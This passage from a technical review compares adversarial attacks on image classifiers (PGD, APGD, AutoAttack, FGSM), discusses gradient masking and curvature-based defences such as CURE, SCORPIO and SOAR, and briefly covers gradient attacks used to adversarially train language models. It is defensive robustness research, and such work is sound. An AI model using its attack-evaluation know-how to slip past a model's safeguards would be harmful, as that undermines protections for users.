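PGD wins on five of the seven networks, by more than seven points on four of them. But Croce and Hein had also tested the network of Carmon et al., and their figures make Doldo and colleagues' APGD result hard to believe. In Croce and Hein's test, a single run of 100 APGD iterations with cross-entropy left 61.74% of images correctly classified. In the newer test, APGD left 69.35% despite using the same loss and five times as many iterations. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 66.63%. APGD probably did not run as intended in the newer tests. With Croce and Hein's figure, APGD beats PGD on this network by about 0.3 points, using fewer iterations.

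The full AutoAttack ensemble left 59.53% accuracy on the same network, 2.5 points below PGD. In tests by Doldo and colleagues, PGD with 1,000 steps came within three points of RobustBench's ensemble figures on CIFAR-10, within seven on CIFAR-100, and within one on ImageNet for all but one of the five networks. The CIFAR-10 range makes the APGD result for XCiT-L12 look suspicious too, because together they imply that APGD was at least 11 points weaker than an ensemble built largely from APGD runs. The results for the two adaptive-smoothing networks are harder to judge because these networks combine the outputs of two classifiers, which may create a loss that APGD handles badly.

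Croce and Hein's comparison covers more networks. At the same number of iterations and restarts, APGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. The comparison favoured PGD because its best version was chosen separately for each network. Doldo and colleagues object that PGD had only 100 steps per restart and could have used its iterations better by restarting whenever it began to cycle. In their tests, though, restarting after cycles improved PGD by less than a point.

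APGD therefore seems slightly stronger than PGD on most networks, but PGD with cycle detection is often the better choice when computation is limited. On three of the networks in the table, it finished within 1.3 points of APGD with less than a tenth as many steps on resistant images. AttackBench's results also support the point about ImageNet, where basic iterative FGSM scored 98.0% and AdvLib's APGD scored 97.0%.

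### Choosing an attack

A short PGD run that stops at the first success is usually enough for a quick check. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network, and the median was also three for most defended ones. Running FGSM as well takes two or three more passes and can reveal gradient masking, which is likely if one FGSM step fools the network more often than twenty PGD steps. The trust region attack is an option for estimating the distance to the nearest error instead of accuracy at one budget.

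AttackBench scores are a poor guide to choosing an attack for training. FGSM's score of 62.9% includes a search over ε, which brings the attack to 60 passes. Training with a fixed ε doesn't need that search, so each attack takes two passes. The benchmark also tests networks that are already trained, so its scores can't show whether training on an attack will lead to catastrophic overfitting. N-FGSM or a few steps of PGD remain sensible choices for training, with a separate multi-step attack to detect such overfitting.

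Published robustness figures should be based on at least AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein describe as a minimum test for new defences. It can also save a lot of computation. For only one defence did they fail to lower the reported accuracy. Its developers had reported 52.81% using a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or about 72,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack left 52.84% with at most 9,727 passes. On one MNIST network, AutoAttack left 93.96% of the digits correctly classified, and the network's developers had proved that no attack within the perturbation budget could leave less than 93.32%.

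Attacks are unlikely to agree so closely when a defence disrupts gradients, and a standard attack then has to be adapted to the defence. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* proposes a classifier whose calculations change abruptly when its initial guess changes from one class to another. The paper attacks two substitutes, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and tests the resulting images on the real network. It also runs Square Attack on the real network and reports the lowest accuracy among these attacks. By this measure, the new classifier raised the robust accuracy of one of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The gain in robust accuracy is small, and attacking a better substitute could erase it.

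### Gradient steps on language models

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computation gradient attacks take when used to train more robust text classifiers. For a language model with N parameters and a text of D tokens (words or parts of words), a forward pass takes about 2ND arithmetic operations. A backward pass that computes only the gradient with respect to the input takes another 2ND, so one attack step takes about 4ND, or about 16 trillion operations for 8 billion parameters and 512 tokens. Tokens are discrete and can't change by small amounts, so the training method that He and colleagues set out to speed up perturbs the model's internal activations instead. Its eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of the computation in each training update. For an 8-billion-parameter model,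 an update took an estimated 167 trillion operations, compared with 3,750 trillion for a method that searches for adversarial changes to the tokens themselves. To reduce the computation further, He and colleagues computed the perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers removed. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this cut the computation per update by about 20%, but the success rate of a test attack on the trained classifier rose from 26% to 33%.

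## What the comparisons show about the shape of the network's function

Some researchers have blamed adversarial examples on networks being too non-linear, and others on their being too linear, as *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) points out. A third account is that a network resists attack better when its loss is closer to linear near the data. Attack comparisons are relevant to this dispute because a one-step attack works best on a linear function, and extra steps help only where the gradient changes.

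### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so dense that every image has one nearby. They called these regions "pockets" and compared them to the rational numbers among the reals. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the idea with a classifier of real numbers that misclassifies only the rational ones. A random real number is irrational with probability one, so this classifier makes no test errors, although every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They object that nothing explains why training would produce such a strange function.

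Adversarial examples can be extremely common and still almost impossible to find at random, even if they don't lie in small pockets of the input space. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues fooled a small sigmoid network on every image with an average change of 0.058 per pixel, which is an L2 length of 1.6 over 784 pixels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. If the boundary were a flat plane 1.6 away from the image, the network would misclassify half of the space, but noise would cross the plane only if its component in that one direction exceeded 1.6, or sixteen standard deviations.

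Other results from the same experiments are also evidence against pockets. A linear classifier, which can't have any, needed an average change of 0.062, about the same as the sigmoid networks. Szegedy and colleagues also trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations made for one network and enlarged to 0.1 per pixel fooled the other on 43% of test images, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. Tiny pockets would be unlikely to occur in the same places in both networks.

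After catastrophic overfitting, a short FGSM step often causes an error and a longer one rarely does, so the errors lie in something like a pocket near the input. One-step adversarial training produces this shape, and ordinary networks don't have it.

### Excess linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. When they moved an MNIST digit along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed almost linearly, and the network misclassified the digit over long unbroken stretches. On adversarial examples that fooled both a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier, the two gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre, matched the maxout network's wrong class 54.3% of the time.

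There are two common objections to this account. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that some linear classifiers are not fragile, so linearity alone can't be the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* cites the many linear pieces that an FGSM step crosses as evidence against the account.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a function with thousands of pieces can still be almost linear if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, as the theorems on random ReLU networks show. Trained networks seem to bend more than random ones. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs in a small CIFAR-10 network on or off. A step of that size would switch about 2% in the first layer of a random network. Neither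 figure measures how much the gradient changes, which is what matters to an attacker.

### Slope and curvature

The first objection no longer holds once slope and curvature are treated separately. In a simple example from *SOAR*, every input varies only along its first coordinate, and the correct output equals that coordinate. Gradient descent learns the first weight correctly but leaves the others at their random starting values, because they don't affect the output on any training input. The resulting function makes no errors on the data.

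An attacker can use those leftover weights. With 3,072 coordinates, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a budget of 8/255, an FGSM step along the unused coordinates shifts the output by about 1.5. If the unused weights were zero, the function would still be linear, but its slope would be so much smaller that no perturbation within the budget could shift the output by more than 0.03.

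The excess linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues describe is a problem of slope, because many small slopes add up and the function doesn't flatten between the image and the decision boundary. They also note that a network with a hidden layer can stay constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs, which a linear model can't do. A robust network needs a gentle slope within the perturbation budget and steeper changes elsewhere, so it has to be non-linear over long distances but can be almost linear over short ones.

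This makes their account compatible with that of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2019), who found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training makes the loss much more linear near the data. They argue that this linearity is a cause of the robustness, not a side effect.

### A bound on the distance to an error

Their argument starts from a bound for two classes. The network classifies an image x correctly as long as its loss stays below ln 2. Let c be the increase in loss needed to reach that threshold, g the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian and u the corresponding eigenvector. If the quadratic model of the loss is accurate, the shortest L2 perturbation r that causes an error satisfies

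(‖g‖/ν) · [√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1] ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · [√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1].

The lower bound holds because a step of length ρ can't raise the modelled loss by more than ‖g‖ρ + ½νρ². Setting this limit equal to c and solving for ρ gives the formula. The upper bound comes from the same calculation for a step along u. As ν approaches zero, the lower bound becomes c/‖g‖, the distance on a tangent plane.

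Suppose that the loss has to rise by 0.6 and that the gradient points along u, so the two bounds are equal:

| Loss near the image | Slope ‖g‖ | Curvature ν | Distance to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep and flat | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gentle and flat | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gentle and curved | 0.6 | 24 | 0.2 |

"Flat" here means without curvature. The second and third networks have the same gradient at the image, but the third makes an error five times closer to the image. A defender who penalised only the gradient could end up with the third network and mistake it for the second.

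Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound that doesn't assume a quadratic model. They use the correct class's lead f instead of the loss. If the curvature of f has a magnitude of at most K everywhere within a distance R of the image, no error lies closer than the smaller of R and

f / (‖∇f‖ + ½KR).

With a lead of 0.6, a slope of 0.6 and K = 24, the best choice of R again gives a distance of 0.2. The guarantee is stronger, but it requires a smooth network and a limit on the curvature throughout the neighbourhood. That limit is hard to compute for a deep network.

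### The gap between one step and many

Because PGD can't improve on FGSM when the loss follows its tangent plane, the difference between their success rates is a rough measure of non-linearity within the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 before and after 20 epochs of extra training on DeepFool perturbations. These are the accuracies at a budget of 4/255:

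| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

After fine-tuning, the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as somewhat paradoxical that the network is harder to fool, but simple attacks fool it almost as often as complex ones. The near-linearity has limits, as the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a gap of 10.3 points at 8/255.

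The gap measures only curvature that turns the gradient or makes the loss peak before the end of the FGSM step. If the loss bends upwards along the gradient and in no other direction, the gradient keeps its direction, so one step works as well as many. The third network in the table of distances could therefore show no gap, even though its curvature brings the nearest error five times closer.

A very large perturbation budget can also hide non-linearity. If both attacks fool the network on nearly every image, their success rates will be close whatever the function's shape.

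### Gaps that come from the attack

A large gap can come from faulty gradients instead of the network's shape. Lee and Chandrakasan studied ordinary networks with no defence. Where rounding corrupts the gradient of a very confident network, they raise the probability of the second most likely class instead. For gradients that change as units switch, they replace ReLU and max pooling with smooth functions during the backward pass. The table shows accuracy at 4/255 before and after both corrections:

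| Network | FGSM | PGD | Corrected FGSM | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 28.66% | 6.26% | 6.89% | 0.07% |
| WideResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 19.78% | 2.02% | 2.88% | 0.36% |
| WideResNet, SVHN (house numbers) | 49.74% | 4.06% | 34.30% | 3.69% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the gap fell from 17.8 points to 2.5. Part of this drop came from extra attempts, because Lee and Chandrakasan ran the corrected attacks on every image on which the original attack had failed. PGD already had the same number of attempts through random restarts, but plain FGSM gives the same result every time. Even so, much of the apparent non-linearity of the first two networks was an artefact of the attack. On SVHN, however, a gap of 30.6 points remained.

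Testing with only a few PGD steps can also make a network look more robust than it is. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights. After five PGD steps, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1%, so the penalty had made errors slower to find but had not removed them.

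Curvature information helped the attacker. Starting PGD along an estimate of the Hessian's top eigenvector instead of at a random point lowered the 7.11% to 4.82% for the same number of backward passes. A start based on BFGS, the method L-BFGS is derived from, lowered it to 3.60%.

A small gap is equally ambiguous, since the loss may be nearly linear or the gradients may mislead both attacks. An attack that uses a different loss, or no gradients, can help show which is the case.

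### Measuring curvature directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also estimated the eigenvalues of the input Hessian on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, using differences between gradients at different points. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, which fits the low rank of the exact Hessian of a ReLU network, although finite differences also reflect kinks that the exact Hessian leaves out. Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the large eigenvalues.

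The gradient lies close to the most curved direction. The average cosine between them was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. For the gentle, curved loss in the earlier example, a cosine of 0.43 gives bounds of 0.200 and 0.213, so even moderate alignment can make the bounds tight.

The rise to 0.90 may be a sign that the scores are nearly linear. If they were exactly linear, all of the loss's curvature would come from the cross-entropy formula, and with two classes it would lie entirely along the gradient.

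The loss's curvature can fall because the scores become less steep, even if they become no more linear, which complicates the main finding. For two classes with linear scores, the curvature of the loss is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of the correct class and w is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. At p = 0.9, halving ‖w‖ from 10 to 5 lowers the curvature from 9 to 2.25, though the scores are linear in both cases. The smaller gap between FGSM and PGD is better evidence that the function became more linear, because a change in slope alone would not change the best attack direction.

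All of these measurements used convolutional networks. Transformers usually have smooth activations and attention layers, so the results for ReLU networks may not apply to them. Tests by Doldo and colleagues provide an indirect comparison. PGD typically needed about as few steps to fool defended XCiT image transformers as to fool convolutional networks.

### The curvature of the decision boundary

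The curvature of the decision boundary, where two class scores are equal, differs from that of the loss. A linear classifier has a perfectly flat boundary but a curved cross-entropy loss. If f is the difference between the scores, the boundary's curvature along a direction t of length 1 that lies within it has the magnitude

|tᵀ(Hessian of f)t| / ‖∇f‖.

For f = a² + b − 1, the boundary is the parabola b = 1 − a². At its top, the second derivative of f along a is 2 and the gradient has length 1, so the boundary's curvature is 2. Multiplying f by ten multiplies the second derivative and the gradient by ten, which leaves the boundary's curvature at 2. Rescaling a network's scores can therefore change the curvature of its loss without moving the boundary.

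Mustafa and colleagues report that a 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues found a strong correlation between adversarial directions and the most curved directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined cross-sections of the boundary and saw flatter, more regular regions after adversarial fine-tuning.

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimates the boundary's curvature using only the network's predicted class. The method finds points on the boundary within a two-dimensional slice of the input space and fits a circle through them. It measures distances in units of the image's distance from the boundary, so a curvature of 1 means the circle's radius equals that distance.

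On CIFAR-10, at L2 distances between 1 and 2, the typical curvature of the decision boundary was 0.53 for an undefended WideResNet and between 0.04 and 0.19 for seven robust ones. On ImageNet, it was about 26 for an undefended ResNet-50 and between 1.2 and 2.2 for three robust ones. Robust networks therefore had much flatter boundaries than undefended ones. Among the robust networks, the link between robustness and flatness was less consistent, as the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study had a slightly more curved boundary than the second most robust.

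These figures describe the boundary far from the image. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and the ImageNet distances started at 30, roughly 15% of a typical image's L2 norm. The attacks were also targeted. For untargeted attacks at distances below 1, the undefended CIFAR-10 network's curvature was only 0.09, so the boundary was nearly flat in the slices measured. Sun notes that untargeted attacks also converge faster, which means high curvature doesn't by itself make an attack succeed.

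A single slice can miss sharp bends, especially if only a few directions are strongly curved. Sun chooses each slice using an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and in a separate test this estimate was off by 38° to 48°.

### Training that penalises curvature

If low curvature causes robustness, training a network to have low curvature should make it robust without any adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with CURE (curvature regularisation), which adds to the loss a multiple of

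‖g(x + hz) − g(x)‖².

Here z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1 and h is a distance. The penalty is zero if the gradient doesn't change over that distance. CURE takes two backward passes per update, compared with about ten for training against a strong attack. Fine-tuning took only 20 epochs. At 8/255, the resulting ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, versus 43.7% with adversarial training and zero with ordinary training.

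Further tests checked for gradient masking. On a larger network, increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left accuracy at 44.5%. The tests did not include AutoAttack, which did not yet exist.

Other researchers have had trouble matching these results. Ma and colleagues, who developed SOAR, could not reproduce them. In tests by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, CURE did much worse than their own method, SCORPIO:

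| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Slope penalty | 82.5% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| CURE | 81.1% | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| SCORPIO | 82.7% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.9% |

SCORPIO runs a short Frank-Wolfe attack on the quadratic model of the loss, then penalises the rise in the real loss at the point the attack reaches. It is close to adversarial training with a different attack, although its name suggests a pure curvature method. With three Frank-Wolfe steps, it needs four forward-backward pairs per image, compared with ten for the PGD attack in the last row.

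Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also used the quadratic model to attack trained networks. With three Frank-Wolfe steps, the attack did slightly better than ten PGD steps on robust networks but much worse on an ordinary one. This is another sign that robust networks have a simpler loss near the data, since an attack based on a quadratic model can only work well where that model approximates the loss accurately.

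### SOAR's failure under a different loss

SOAR penalises an upper bound on the quadratic model's highest loss within the budget, so it covers both slope and curvature. Confident predictions make both hard to penalise. Suppose a two-class network has linear scores, the correct class leads by 10, and the attacker can reduce the lead by 10 per unit of distance. The boundary is then 1 unit away. But the loss at the image is almost zero, as are its slope and curvature, so a penalty computed there would have almost nothing to correct. The bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues would put the nearest error 17 units away.

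The developers of SOAR saw this happen in early experiments, where networks became nearly 100% confident and masked their gradients. They therefore compute the penalty after a one-step attack with half the budget, where the network is less confident. The following accuracies at 8/255 suggest that this only partly solved the problem. All three networks are CIFAR-10 ResNet-10s, and the slope-only method uses the same approach without the curvature term:

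| Attack | SOAR | Slope only | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.15% | 36.96% | 50.96% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.06% | 32.28% | 42.86% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 54.69% | 31.89% | 42.17% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 53.40% | 31.15% | 41.57% |
| Targeted APGD, DLR loss | 18.25% | 27.56% | 38.99% |
| Square Attack | 35.94% | 35.92% | 47.84% |

SOAR looks far more robust than PGD training under every attack based on cross-entropy, but it is the weakest of the three defenses under targeted APGD with the DLR loss, one of the four parts of AutoAttack. Adding curvature to the penalty raised apparent robustness by more than 20 points but lowered robustness under the strongest attack by nine.

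SOAR had passed several of the usual checks for gradient masking. Running PGD for fifty times as many steps lowered its accuracy by little more than a point, and SimBA, a gradient-free attack, left its accuracy at 68.57%. SimBA was too weak to reveal the masking, since Square Attack, which also uses no gradients, cut accuracy to about half that level.

*SOAR* offers three possible explanations: the network may have overfitted to attacks based on cross-entropy, it may partly mask its gradients, or the quadratic model may be too inaccurate at this budget. The paper supports the third by noting that SOAR's improvement is more consistent at 4/255. But even at that budget, SOAR's accuracy under targeted APGD was 52.64%, compared with 60.11% for PGD training.

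Qian and colleagues found a similar fall, from about 56% under PGD to 20% under AutoAttack, but it is doubtful that their tests are independent confirmation. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* reports clean and PGD accuracies for SOAR that match the original paper's to the second decimal, although the network is supposed to be a ResNet-18. Four of SOAR's original CIFAR-10 figures, including the 18.25%, also appear in its table for MNIST. The original results also lack the warning sign of masking seen in Qian and colleagues' tests, since PGD was 11 points stronger than FGSM.

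SOAR's failure weakens the evidence that low curvature causes robustness, though it doesn't refute the link between them. A penalty on the cross-entropy loss can flatten that loss around an image while leaving the decision boundary close to the image. CURE acts on the same loss, and its original tests relied on PGD and a gradient-free attack, much like the tests that SOAR passed. SCORPIO has somewhat better support, because its accuracy fell by less than two points when the attacker switched to a margin loss. However, its targeted tests used random wrong classes, which are usually harder to reach than the most likely wrong classes, which AutoAttack targets.
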